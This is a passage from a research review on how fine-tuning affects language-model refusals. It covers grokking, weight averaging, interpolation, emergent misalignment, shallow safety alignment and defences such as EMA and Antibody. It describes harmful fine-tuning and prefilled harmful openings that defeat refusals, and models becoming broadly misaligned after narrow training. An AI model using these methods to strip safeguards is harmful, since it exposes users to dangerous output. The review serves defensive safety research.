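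Models can keep improving during fine-tuning after their loss on held-out examples starts to rise, which is the usual signal to stop. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on 5,000 examples of each of four tasks. The held-out loss was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, by 40 to 120 per cent on the harder tasks, yet an automatic judge rated the models' answers as good or better after eight epochs. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B trained on easy household tasks in a text-based game for 50 epochs. Its success on harder, unseen tasks could keep rising long after the held-out loss began to rise, although some checkpoints suddenly did much worse.

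These results are a good reason not to choose a stopping point by held-out loss alone. They are weaker evidence of grokking, in which held-out loss eventually falls again. A model can give better answers while its held-out loss rises if it becomes overconfident in the answers it still gets wrong.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained for a fixed number of steps learned to reason better from many passes over a small dataset than from fewer passes over a large one. The gains levelled off at around 32 to 64 epochs, once the models could predict nearly every token of the training data. This is almost the reverse of grokking, where most of the improvement comes after that point.

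### Learning rates and analogical reasoning

A high learning rate can prevent a general solution from forming. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on facts about two groups of invented entities. The groups had the same internal structure, so each entity had a counterpart in the other group, as the sun corresponds to the nucleus when the solar system is compared to an atom. Training included most of the counterpart pairs, and the transformers had to infer the rest from the structure.

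The network first memorized its training facts, then learned to combine two facts, and only later learned analogical reasoning, which meant finding unseen counterparts. When the learning rate was too high, it had trouble with the second stage and did not reliably reach the third. At smaller rates it went through all three. Deeper networks did badly at the default learning rate but well at a more suitable one. Moderate weight decay (0.01 or 0.1) made analogical reasoning appear earlier, while a decay of 1 prevented it without affecting the ability to combine facts.

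In one setting, the network learned to find counterparts and then gradually lost the ability as training continued. Weight decay was zero, so it can't have caused the decline. Minegishi and colleagues think fitting the training data ever more closely disrupted the structure that the analogies depended on.

However, by default the network trains on nine of the ten counterpart pairs, which leaves only one for the test. Each result averages three runs. The large differences between settings are probably real, but the exact timing is uncertain.

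### Whether grokking is an edge case

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking has little practical relevance. It occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data, but mostly by starting from unusually large weights, as Liu and colleagues did. Attempts to find standard grokking in realistic conditions had failed by the time Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote.

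They add that the sudden jump often comes from measuring accuracy. A network might steadily raise the probability of the right answer from 1 to 99 per cent, but its accuracy on that question stays at zero until the right answer becomes more probable than every wrong one. If this happens at about the same time for many questions, overall accuracy jumps even though the network has improved steadily. Plots of the loss usually show a less abrupt change.

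The choice of metric can explain the suddenness of the improvement better than its delay. In the division experiment, the loss on held-out examples rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it started to fall. Muckatira and colleagues also found that a continuous measure, the difference in log-probability between the two sentences, mostly improved over the same period as accuracy.

The objection about realistic conditions is harder to answer, because pretrained models don't start from large random weights and fine-tuning rarely lasts thousands of epochs. Jeffares and van der Schaar do accept that robustness and performance on unfamiliar kinds of data can keep improving after ordinary test performance has levelled off, which is a weaker claim but more relevant to safety.

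### The analogy with emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues compared emergent misalignment with grokking because the training loss fell a lot before their insecure-code models became broadly misaligned. In their reply to referees, in the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* paper, they call the similarity superficial. They report that, unlike in grokking, weight decay is not crucial for emergent misalignment and training for several epochs does not increase it. The reply gives no figures for either result.

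One referee objected that the secure and insecure models diverged after only 40 steps, whereas grokking takes thousands. The step count is weak evidence by itself, because the ridge-regression formulas allow a delay of almost any length. A stronger objection is that the model has already generalized the narrow task by the time its bad behaviour spreads to other areas. A network about to grok gets its training examples right but fails on new examples of the same task. A model trained on insecure code already writes insecure code on new tasks when the broad misalignment appears, and in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs it never saw an example twice.

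The idea of competing solutions may still apply. If broad misalignment is the more efficient solution, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found, and efficiency has the same effect here as in arithmetic, stronger weight decay should make misalignment spread more. The evidence so far, including the result in the reply to referees, doesn't support this. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that changing the weight decay had little effect on how far dangerous advice spread to other topics. But most fine-tuning runs are too short for weight decay to have much effect, so these may be weak tests.

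The finding about epochs also fits poorly with the overtraining view. If extra steps are harmful in themselves, several epochs should produce more misalignment than one. Perhaps misalignment had levelled off by the end of the first epoch, but we can't tell without results for each epoch. In the *BLOCK-EM* experiments, misalignment did grow with more epochs, though only after a penalty had held it down.

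### Safety training far past convergence

No published experiment appears to have trained refusals, or any other safety behaviour, far past the point where the loss levels off and then measured how broadly the behaviour applies. One may exist, but the studies of very long fine-tuning described above all measure abilities such as reasoning.

Results from arithmetic are a poor guide to what such an experiment would find. In modular division, the simplest solution that fits all the training data is the correct one, but in safety training, a rule simpler than the correct one may fit equally well. If every dangerous prompt in the data contains an alarming word and no harmless prompt does, refusing whenever such a word appears gives a perfect score. If the data contain only refusals, refusing everything also gives a perfect score. Longer training might strengthen a crude rule, so that the model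 refuses more harmless requests while still failing to refuse disguised harmful ones.

A useful experiment would therefore train a model on both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless prompts that look dangerous. Researchers could train for 1, 10 and 100 epochs at two strengths of weight decay, with several seeds each. At each checkpoint they would measure ASR on kinds of harmful request missing from the training data, the share of harmless lookalikes the model answers, and how many steps of benign fine-tuning undo the refusals. If ASR on the new kinds of request stayed high long after the model had learned its training examples and then fell, while the model still answered the harmless lookalikes, that would be good evidence of grokking in safety training.

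## What averaging and interpolating weights does to behaviour

A developer can combine weights without retraining, either by mixing the fine-tuned model with the original or by averaging several checkpoints. This takes minutes, and some researchers report that the combined model keeps the new skill while losing much of the damage from fine-tuning. If combining weights separates wanted from unwanted behaviour, it would be more useful than a smaller learning rate, but it could simply undo part of the fine-tuning.

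### Three ways of combining weights

Linear interpolation mixes two models weight by weight:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

Suppose A is the original model and B is the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.200 to 0.204, the model halfway between them (α = 0.5) has a value of 0.202 for that weight.

Averaging along one run combines k checkpoints from the same training run:

θ_avg = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_k)/k

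Averaging the weights of several checkpoints keeps what they have in common and partly cancels the random part of each. If the random parts are independent, averaging nine checkpoints cuts the noise to a third, much as lowering the learning rate at the end of a run would. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) traces the method to stochastic weight averaging, introduced by Izmailov and colleagues in 2018, which often reaches flatter solutions. In pretraining, the gains are larger when the learning rate is high and the checkpoints are well spaced, as one would expect if averaging works by removing noise.

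An exponential moving average (EMA) updates a running average m at every step. With an averaging weight w between 0 and 1,

mₜ = w·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − w)θₜ

If the average starts at the original weights θ₀, this works out as

mₜ = wᵗθ₀ + (1 − w)(θₜ + wθₜ₋₁ + w²θₜ₋₂ + … + wᵗ⁻¹θ₁)

With w = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. With w = 0.25, it covers little more than the last one.

### Why the straight path matters

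An average of two good models can be a bad model. For example, the two-weight network with the loss (uv − 1)² is perfect at u = v = 1 and also at u = v = −1. Halfway between them both weights are zero, and the loss is 1. Researchers call such a rise a barrier, and measure its height as the most by which the loss on the straight path exceeds a straight line between the two end losses:

barrier = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B)]

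Two models are linearly connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), this typically requires either shared early training or reordering one model's neurons to match the other's. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually meet the first condition. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they also lie closer together than independently trained models, which lowers the theoretical limit on how much merging can hurt performance.

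But a common starting point doesn't guarantee a path of low loss between two models. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took McCoy, Min and Linzen's BERT models, which differed only in their random seeds. They picked the five that did best and the five that did worst on sentence pairs with the same words in a different order. Models within each group were well connected, but the loss on ordinary test sentences rose along the paths between the groups.

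The models had therefore settled in separate basins, one for models that use sentence structure and one for models that mostly compare words. A model's basin was a much better predictor than its sharpness of how it handled the reordered sentences. On a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, late training moved some word-comparing models near the boundary towards the better basin, but fixed those near the centre of their basin more firmly in place.

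Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, controlled the rules directly. They trained image classifiers on pictures to which they had added a small box whose position gave away the answer, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without boxes. These are the accuracies of classifiers whose original training data had boxes in 60 per cent of the pictures (all in per cent):

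| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Box in a random place | Correct box on the wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

All three methods do about equally well on clean pictures. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the classifier still follows the box even when the picture shows something else, and it remains linearly connected to the model it started from. The third method adds one loss term that encourages a barrier between the old and new weights and another that makes the classifier's internal features the same with and without the box, and its classifiers ignore the box. A large learning rate could also produce a barrier and change which rule the classifier follows, though Lubana and colleagues warn that it probably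 distorts much of what the model learned before.

From these results they conjecture that if no straight path with low loss connects two models, even after reordering neurons, the models must use different rules. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. They also point out that models with different rules can still be connected by such a path. Finding one between an original and a fine-tuned model is therefore no evidence that the two behave alike on unfamiliar prompts.

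Newer work on language models finds that connectivity depends on the task. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) compares adapters (small trained additions to a frozen model) for the same task in English and in another language. For sentence inference and question answering, there is no barrier between the two adapters, and the English adapter already works in the other language. For mathematics, the adapters are not connected. *MI-Distillation* (2026) mixes an ordinary instruction-following model with one trained for long reasoning, and the written solutions change gradually from one style to the other as the mixture changes. Mixtures of related language models are therefore often usable, but these results don't show what happens to the models' unwanted behaviours.

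### Kim and colleagues' moving average

Kim and colleagues propose using an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights to preserve refusals during benign fine-tuning without safety data. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, EMA lowers the attack success rate, measured by keyword scoring, from 15.96 to 2.70 per cent when fine-tuning on Dolly and from 18.46 to 3.08 per cent on Alpaca. The MT-Bench score falls slightly on Dolly, from 4.46 to 4.33, and rises on Alpaca, from 4.98 to 5.38.

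These results are better than those from tuning the learning rate and batch size, and a general tendency to refuse doesn't explain them. On WildJailbreak, where harmful and harmless prompts look alike, the share of harmless prompts answered exceeds the share of harmful ones answered by 43 points for Llama with EMA, compared with 26 for the best tuned settings. The gap is 29 points against 12 for Phi-3, and 17 against 13 for Qwen2.5. With EMA, Qwen2.5 does slightly worse than the tuned model on the harmful prompts, with an ASR of 70.55 per cent against 66.70, but it answers more of the harmless ones.

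Kim and colleagues also varied the averaging weight and how often they applied the average, using Dolly:

| Averaging weight | Applied every | MT-Bench | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | – | 4.46 | 15.96 |
| 0.01 | step | 4.00 | 10.19 |
| 0.25 | step | 4.33 | 2.70 |
| 0.4 | step | 3.29 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 (implied) | 5 steps | 3.56 | 12.12 |
| 0.25 (implied) | 10 steps | 3.51 | 12.69 |

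The description of the main experiments gives the averaging weight as 0.1, but the ablation attributes the same 2.70 per cent to 0.25.

The arithmetic doesn't support their explanation that the average retains safety knowledge from the original weights. With an averaging weight of 0.25, the original weights make up 0.25¹⁰ of the average after ten steps, or about one part in a million. By the end of an epoch on Dolly (1,800 steps), their share is negligible.

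The average is also almost identical to the ordinary fine-tuned model. If all steps have the same length, the average is at most w/(1 − w) steps behind the current weights, which is a third of a step when w is 0.25. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the difference is roughly 0.000007 per weight. Moving back a third of a step out of 1,800 seems very unlikely to prevent five-sixths of the unsafe answers.

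Perhaps the training code puts the average back into the model at every step, so that the next step starts from there. In that case the original weights have no special role either. If the optimizer proposes a change Δ, the model moves from θ to

wθ + (1 − w)(θ + Δ) = θ + (1 − w)Δ

Each step is a quarter shorter. Kim and colleagues used no weight decay, so this is the same as lowering the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Their best tuned settings gave an ASR of 4.62 per cent, so such a small cut in the learning rate is unlikely to give 2.70 per cent.

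A third possibility is that the code mixes in the original weights θ₀ at every step, instead of the previous average. This would keep the model close to θ₀, because the pull back grows with distance. If every step pointed the same way, the model would stop moving away once it was (1 − w)/w steps from θ₀. The next table compares what the three procedures imply. The calculation is new, not from Kim and colleagues' paper.

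| | w = 0.01 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.25, every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate average: steps behind the current weights | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| Average put back: equivalent learning rate (10⁻⁵) | 1.98 | 1.50 | 1.20 | about 1.50 |
| Original mixed in: greatest distance from it, in steps | 99 | 3 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Measured ASR (%) | 10.19 | 2.70 | 0.0 | 12.69 |

Only the third procedure comes close to the measured pattern. Putting the average back shortens the total movement by a quarter whether it happens at every step or every tenth, so it can't easily explain why ASR is 2.70 per cent in one case and 12.69 per cent in the other. But the third procedure doesn't fit the MT-Bench result. It keeps the model within 1.5 steps of the original, so the model should be about as useful as the original, yet its MT-Bench score is the lowest in the experiment.

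Kim and colleagues don't make clear whether they kept the average separate or put it back into the model. They write that they optimize the current weights while the average is "updated concurrently", which suggests a separate average, but elsewhere they describe the method as a change to the updates themselves. Their appendix gives the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and hardware, but not this detail.

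Chance may also have contributed to the result. An averaging weight of 0.01 changes almost nothing under either of the first two procedures, yet ASR fell from 15.96 to 10.19 per cent, which is 30 fewer unsafe answers out of 520. If one of those procedures was the one used, two nearly identical runs can differ by almost 6 points. So the safety gain from EMA may be real, but its cause is unknown, and a developer who copies the formula as written has little reason to expect the same result.

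### Mixing with the original model

Kim and colleagues' simpler experiment is easier to interpret. They mixed the weights of the finished model with those of the original, and when each contributed half, ASR fell below 3 per cent while usefulness stayed fairly steady. An equal mix halves the distance from the original weights, so the result fits their finding that models further from the original are less safe.

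Mixing weights isn't necessarily better than training more gently. If the gradients didn't change as the weights moved, a run at half the learning rate would end at the same point as an equal mixture of the original and fully trained weights. Any advantage of mixing must therefore come from changes in the gradients. A run with small steps spends longer learning the coarse parts of the task that come first, while a mixture keeps a fraction of every update from the full run, including the last refinements.

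*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that this matters. The researchers started with models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They fine-tuned a model on 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard, or 100 of putting plates in a rack, and then mixed its weights with the original model's. They chose the mixing ratio on one unfamiliar scene and tested the result on others.

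On unfamiliar versions of the task, ordinary fine-tuning and its usual variants succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time on average. Mixtures of the original and fine-tuned weights succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on the plates task and nearly 80 per cent on the whiteboard task. They also did about as well as the original model on 44 other tasks. In simulation, mixtures close to the original model almost never completed the new task, and the best-performing mixture was weighted mostly towards the fine-tuned model. A mixture can thus generalize better than either of the models it combines, so interpolating weights doesn't simply shift behaviour from one model's to the other's.

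To see whether a lower learning rate or earlier stopping would work as well as the mixture, Yadav and colleagues tried four learning rates on one simulated task and tested a checkpoint every 100 steps. Lower rates slowed the loss of general skills but didn't stop it, and they made the robot worse at unfamiliar versions of the new task. No combination of rate and stopping point matched the mixture's balance between general skills and the new task. The comparison is fairly direct, but it covers one simulated task, and the real-robot scores come from only ten trials per condition.

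Yadav and colleagues suggest that mixing produces weights that no checkpoint in the run has. The path of the run was far from straight, with successive stretches pointing in quite different directions. Nearly all neural network training follows such a path because each batch adds its own noise, so the path's shape can't by itself explain why the mixture is better. Yadav and colleagues say they don't understand all the reasons. Their most informative clue is that mixing helped more when the original model had trained on more data. This suggests that the benefit comes from what the original model already knew, and that mixing helps little where the original has nothing useful to contribute.

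Whether mixing weights makes a language model safer also depends on the starting model it is mixed with. Kim and colleagues use a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixes instruction-tuned models with the pretrained models they came from, to make the tuned models' confidence match their accuracy more closely. This moves a model back towards a point before its safety training, so one would expect it to weaken refusals.

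Stronger correction can also remove the skill learned in fine-tuning. *TRACE* (2026) tests repair methods for a company that fine-tunes models for many customers and repairs them all at the same strength. One customer trains on harmful examples and another on dialogue summaries. Raising the strength of an existing method, RESTA, lifts the first model's safety rate from 10.5 to 74.4 per cent but cuts the second model's task accuracy from 50.4 to 6.3 per cent. Kim and colleagues' half-and-half mixture is therefore not a safe default for other models, because a strength that suits a badly damaged model can ruin one with little damage.

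The timing of averaging may also matter. *ORBIT* (2026) studies severe forgetting in language models that learn to retrieve items by generating text. Neither weight decay nor averaging once after training kept both the old language ability and the new skill. The only two methods that kept a useful amount of both averaged repeatedly during training. One averaged every 2,000 to 3,000 steps, which let the model move much further between averages than it would if each step were averaged with the previous one. This supports the idea that an average helps only if it includes a model from well before the damage.

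### Averaging checkpoints in preference training

Averaging checkpoints from a single run leaves out the original model, so it tests whether removing noise improves behaviour. In *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, Yu and Choi (2025) tried this on safety training. They trained the chat version of Gemma-2B with LoRA on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a method that trains the model to make preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. The run lasted 28,641 steps, with a checkpoint about every 1,000.

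Researchers compared plain averages with averages that give more weight to checkpoints with lower training loss. Late in a run the losses are nearly equal, so weighting by 1/loss alone would barely differ from a plain average. They therefore added a factor that reduces a checkpoint's weight according to its rank. The best combination used five checkpoints, taking every third one. It scored 0.99 per cent higher than the final checkpoint on a combined measure of ToxiGen, a test of toxic content, and TruthfulQA.

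That gain is small and probably an overestimate, because Yu and Choi tried many combinations and chose the best by its score on the same tests. With the same procedure on mathematics, the best average beat the final checkpoint by 1.76 per cent. Yu and Choi didn't test whether the model refused new kinds of harmful request or kept its refusals through later fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that averaging makes safety training less shallow.

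Averaging the late checkpoints of one run should remove noise, but probably not a shallow rule or a harmful habit, because the checkpoints usually share their faults. In Zhou and Rodolà (2026), *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, an equal mixture of two misaligned models, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice, kept 92 to 95 per cent of the broad misalignment expected from averaging their two rates. Mixing either kind of model with a harmless adapter in equal parts left about 1 per cent. This suggests that averaging preserves what the models share.

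### Whether mixing separates narrow from broad misalignment

Zhou and Rodolà's main experiment addresses separation directly. They took four publicly released LoRA adapters that make a model give bad advice on one topic and also make it broadly misaligned. They then weakened each adapter by mixing in another:

mixed change = (1 − λ) × misaligned adapter + λ × other adapter

The other adapter was either random or trained on something harmless, and they scaled it to the same size as the first. They report how much of each behaviour remained, as a share of its original rate. With a quarter of a random adapter mixed in, the results were:

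| Model and training data | Broad misalignment kept (%) | Bad advice on the training topic kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, medical | 38 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, financial | 87 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 36 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, financial | 60 | 68 |

When the misaligned adapter was interpolated towards a harmless one, broad misalignment fell significantly faster in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly slower in none. Shrinking the misaligned adapter, which is the same as interpolating towards the original model, showed the same tendency. The order was the same at every scoring threshold tested. Interpolation therefore weakens some behaviours sooner than others, usually starting with broad misalignment.

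Mukherjee and colleagues' curve for the spread of bad advice implies that training less has a similar effect, so this is not yet evidence of a useful separation between narrow and broad behaviour. Suppose a model starts at the rates of Kaczér and colleagues' medically trained model (76 per cent on medical questions and 22 per cent on general ones) and follows that curve with a slope of 0.8. If its medical rate falls to 67 per cent of its starting value, its general rate should fall to about 43 per cent of its starting value. Zhou and Rodolà measured 38 per cent. When they mixed in 40 per cent of a harmless adapter, the Qwen medical model kept 37 per cent of the narrow behaviour. The curve then predicts that it would keep 16 per cent of the broad behaviour, and they measured 10 per cent.

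The match is rough, since the starting rates come from another model and the slope is only a typical value. But it suggests that most of the difference would appear in any model that had learned the bad advice less well. If so, interpolation moves the model back down roughly the same curve it climbed during training, perhaps with a small extra benefit.

Part of that benefit may come from how the adapter stores the two behaviours. Zhou and Rodolà deleted random entries from each adapter, without combining it with a second one. The narrow behaviour survived better in all 30 comparisons, which they take to mean that the model stores it more redundantly. The starting rates could also account for some of this difference.

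Interpolation also does not look better than the alternatives for limiting misalignment. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate let Schreiber and Goldstein keep most of the skill at writing insecure code without significant misalignment. In the Qwen medical model, Zhou and Rodolà's mixtures lost a third of the narrow behaviour and still kept more than a third of the broad harm. This comparison is unfair to mixing because bad medical advice is a harder case, in which early stopping also lost much of the learning. No one appears to have compared a mixture with an earlier checkpoint from the same run at the same level of narrow skill.

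On balance, interpolation mostly moves a language model back towards what it was before fine-tuning. This can still be useful when the old behaviour is fragile and the new skill is robust, as with refusals after training on Dolly. The robot results show that mixing weights can do more than gentler training in at least one setting, so it is too early to treat the two as equivalent.

Because the decay is uneven, mixing weights is a risky way to repair a suspect model. A developer who tests the mixed model on general questions may find nothing wrong, even though it still gives dangerous advice on the topic it was trained on. Tests after merging therefore need to cover that topic.

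## Whether safety training can be optimized to go deeper

Mixing weights, lowering the learning rate and stopping early are all meant to protect refusals after safety training. A developer could instead change the safety training itself so that refusals are harder to undo.

In June 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues reported in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They fed the same harmful answers to chat models and to the base models they were trained from, and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later. They call this shallow safety alignment, with "shallow" referring to position in the answer, and argue that it helps explain why new prompts or a little further training can defeat the refusals.

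Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to harmful test prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model, without safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it only makes such openings more likely. The protection is weak without such an opening. When the researchers gave the chat models the start of a harmful answer to continue, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as the supplied text got longer. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the model's predictions most for the early tokens, and raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six steps.

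More than two years later, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. It trains a model to assess a request and record a decision before answering, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports a related weakness in reasoning models, whose safety training often relies on superficial features of formatting and wording. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models. They wanted refusals that didn't depend on a few fragile components, preserved general ability and responded to small corrections, but no method achieved all three.

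### Why the objective favours the first tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues trace the problem to what safety training rewards. In supervised training, the model imitates refusals written by people, who don't naturally write answers that begin to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it gets almost no penalty for what it would do after a harmful opening. A model can therefore do almost perfectly on either objective without learning to recover from a harmful opening. Changing the learning rate doesn't supply the missing examples, though it might affect how the model generalizes to such cases.

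Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that most of the learning signal may come from the opening of a refusal, even when the model trains on whole refusals. Once a refusal has begun, a base model can already predict much of the rest. The model learns little from these predictable tokens because the gradient for a token's score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability.

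They prove a general version. If the base model gives every token after some position a probability above 1 − ε, then at the start of training

size of the gradient of the token probabilities < C√(2ε)

where C limits how fast the token scores change with the weights. The argument covers both supervised training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the safe answer in each pair to the unsafe one.

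The measured probabilities are too low for this to be the whole explanation. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as high for ordinary text. At 0.5, the gradient for a token's score is still half its maximum, and a long refusal has far more late tokens than early ones. Perhaps the early tokens dominate because most refusals open with the same few words. The gradients from those words would then add up across examples, while the gradients from the more varied later tokens would partly cancel.

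*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that process them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. The paper also concludes that supervised training, reinforcement learning and DPO all have this problem.

If safety training is shallow because of its objective, changing the objective should help more than changing the optimizer. Qi, Panda and colleagues added training examples that start with a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal. This made the trained model differ from the base model at later tokens, and often made it more robust. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) adds a reward for consistency between a reasoning model's hidden states and its text, and gives a proof that superficially safe policies are then no longer local optima, so training should not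 settle on them.

### How little it takes to restore refusals

If safety training mostly changes the opening of a response, benign fine-tuning could override refusals without erasing the mechanism underlying them, and refusals should be easy to restore. The recovery experiments in *When Safety Routing Breaks* support this. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples broke the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to zero. After 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

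The repair was probably too small to have reversed the damage weight by weight. If Guo and colleagues used the same settings as in their original safety training (five epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 20), ten examples give five steps, which can move each weight by about 0.0001. The 25 steps of benign fine-tuning, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, could move each weight by about 0.00125, more than ten times as far. This suggests that the model still had most of what it needed to refuse.

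Two controls would strengthen the argument. One is to fine-tune a model with no safety training on the same ten examples and see whether it learns to refuse as quickly. The other is to test the repaired models on harmless requests, because ten refusals might teach a model to refuse everything. Guo and colleagues' general tests after recovery (MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy) measure knowledge and comprehension, so they could easily miss refusals of harmless requests.

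Refusals also came back without any change to the weights. When Guo and colleagues made the damaged Llama model begin its answers with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", ASR fell from 59.60 to 2.12 per cent in the version first trained on about 10,000 refusals, and from 85.70 to 34.85 per cent in the version trained on 256. They reason that a fixed phrase contains no knowledge about safety, so the model must have kept that knowledge.

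However, a similar phrase also works on models that never had safety training. "I apologize" alone cut the Llama-2 base model's harmful answers from 68.6 to 14.4 per cent, because a refusal is a natural way to continue an apology. The model with more safety training probably did retain something from it, since its 2.12 per cent is well below 14.4 per cent. The 34.85 per cent result is not evidence of this. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differ.

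Evidence from inside the models, such as the refusal signal that survived in Guo and colleagues' damaged model, is more convincing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. A linear classifier could separate harmful answers from harmless ones using the hidden states at those tokens, and the separation became clearer when the tokens were inserted later in the answer. A model can therefore detect harmful content and still continue writing it.

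### Whether more safety training helps

Guo and colleagues' two amounts of safety training also show whether more of the same training makes refusals last longer. The settings were the same, so about 10,000 examples gave roughly 40 times as many steps as 256. These are the ASRs after full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples (in per cent):

| Model and benign data | No extra safety training | 256 refusals | About 10,000 refusals |
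|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |

The larger dataset gives better results than the smaller one in every row, by 5 to 26 points, but every model still loses most of its refusals. Models trained on only 256 examples end up less safe than those with no extra safety training, even though their ASR was zero before benign fine-tuning. So an ASR of zero right after safety training is a poor guide to how long the refusals will last.

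This comparison changes both the number of steps and the variety of examples. No one appears to have measured how deep refusals go in safety-training runs that differ only in learning rate or schedule. The closest experiments change the optimization to favour flat regions of the loss surface during safety training.

### Antibody

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, want to protect models that customers will fine-tune on data containing some harmful examples. During safety training, they measure how much a small change to the weights could lower the loss on harmful answers:

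L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min over ‖φ − θ‖ ≤ ρ of L_harm(φ)

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for the nearby weights with the highest loss, whereas Antibody looks for those with the lowest loss on harmful answers, because harmful fine-tuning would move the model towards them. For a small ρ, L_sharp is about ρ times the size of the gradient of L_harm. "Flat" therefore mainly means that harmful examples produce small gradients, so the model learns little from them at first.

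Each step of safety training works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss and move a distance ρ downhill, to weights φ that imitate a model under attack.
2. Use the gradients at θ and φ to find the direction that reduces L_sharp.
3. Add λ times that direction to the ordinary safety gradient. The method chooses λ so that L_sharp falls by a set minimum, and λ is zero if the ordinary gradient already achieves this.
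4. Also train the model to refuse harmful prompts when its weights are at φ.

Antibody also changes the customer's fine-tuning, giving more weight to examples where the model assigns the target answer a high probability relative to a generic refusal. Each example's score is the log of the ratio of these two probabilities. With a temperature of 1, an example that scores 2 counts about 55 times as much as one that scores −2.

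In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 1,000 examples, of which 80 per cent were school mathematics and 20 per cent were harmful. They compared Antibody with ordinary training, with two other changes to safety training (Vaccine and Booster), and with Lisa, which alternates between safety examples and the customer's data:

| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
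|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| Vaccine | 23.60 | 11.70 |
| Booster | 9.06 | 16.27 |
| Lisa | 5.86 | 9.23 |
| Antibody, flatness term only | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| Antibody, with example weights added | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| Antibody, complete | 1.24 | 15.07 |

On its own, the flatness term nearly halves the rate of harmful answers and improves accuracy. But it accounts for less than half of the total improvement, and the rest comes from reweighting the examples and the extra refusal training. It also does worse than Booster, which uses the same update with a constant λ, so choosing λ at each step has no clear advantage in this test.

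When all 1,000 examples were benign, ordinary training led to harmful answers 2.05 per cent of the time and Antibody 0.95 per cent, so there was little damage to prevent. These runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for about 1,250 steps. Guo and colleagues caused far more damage with 25 steps of full fine-tuning at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The data and models also differ, but the contrast fits Kim and colleagues' view that gentle settings prevent much of the loss of safety.

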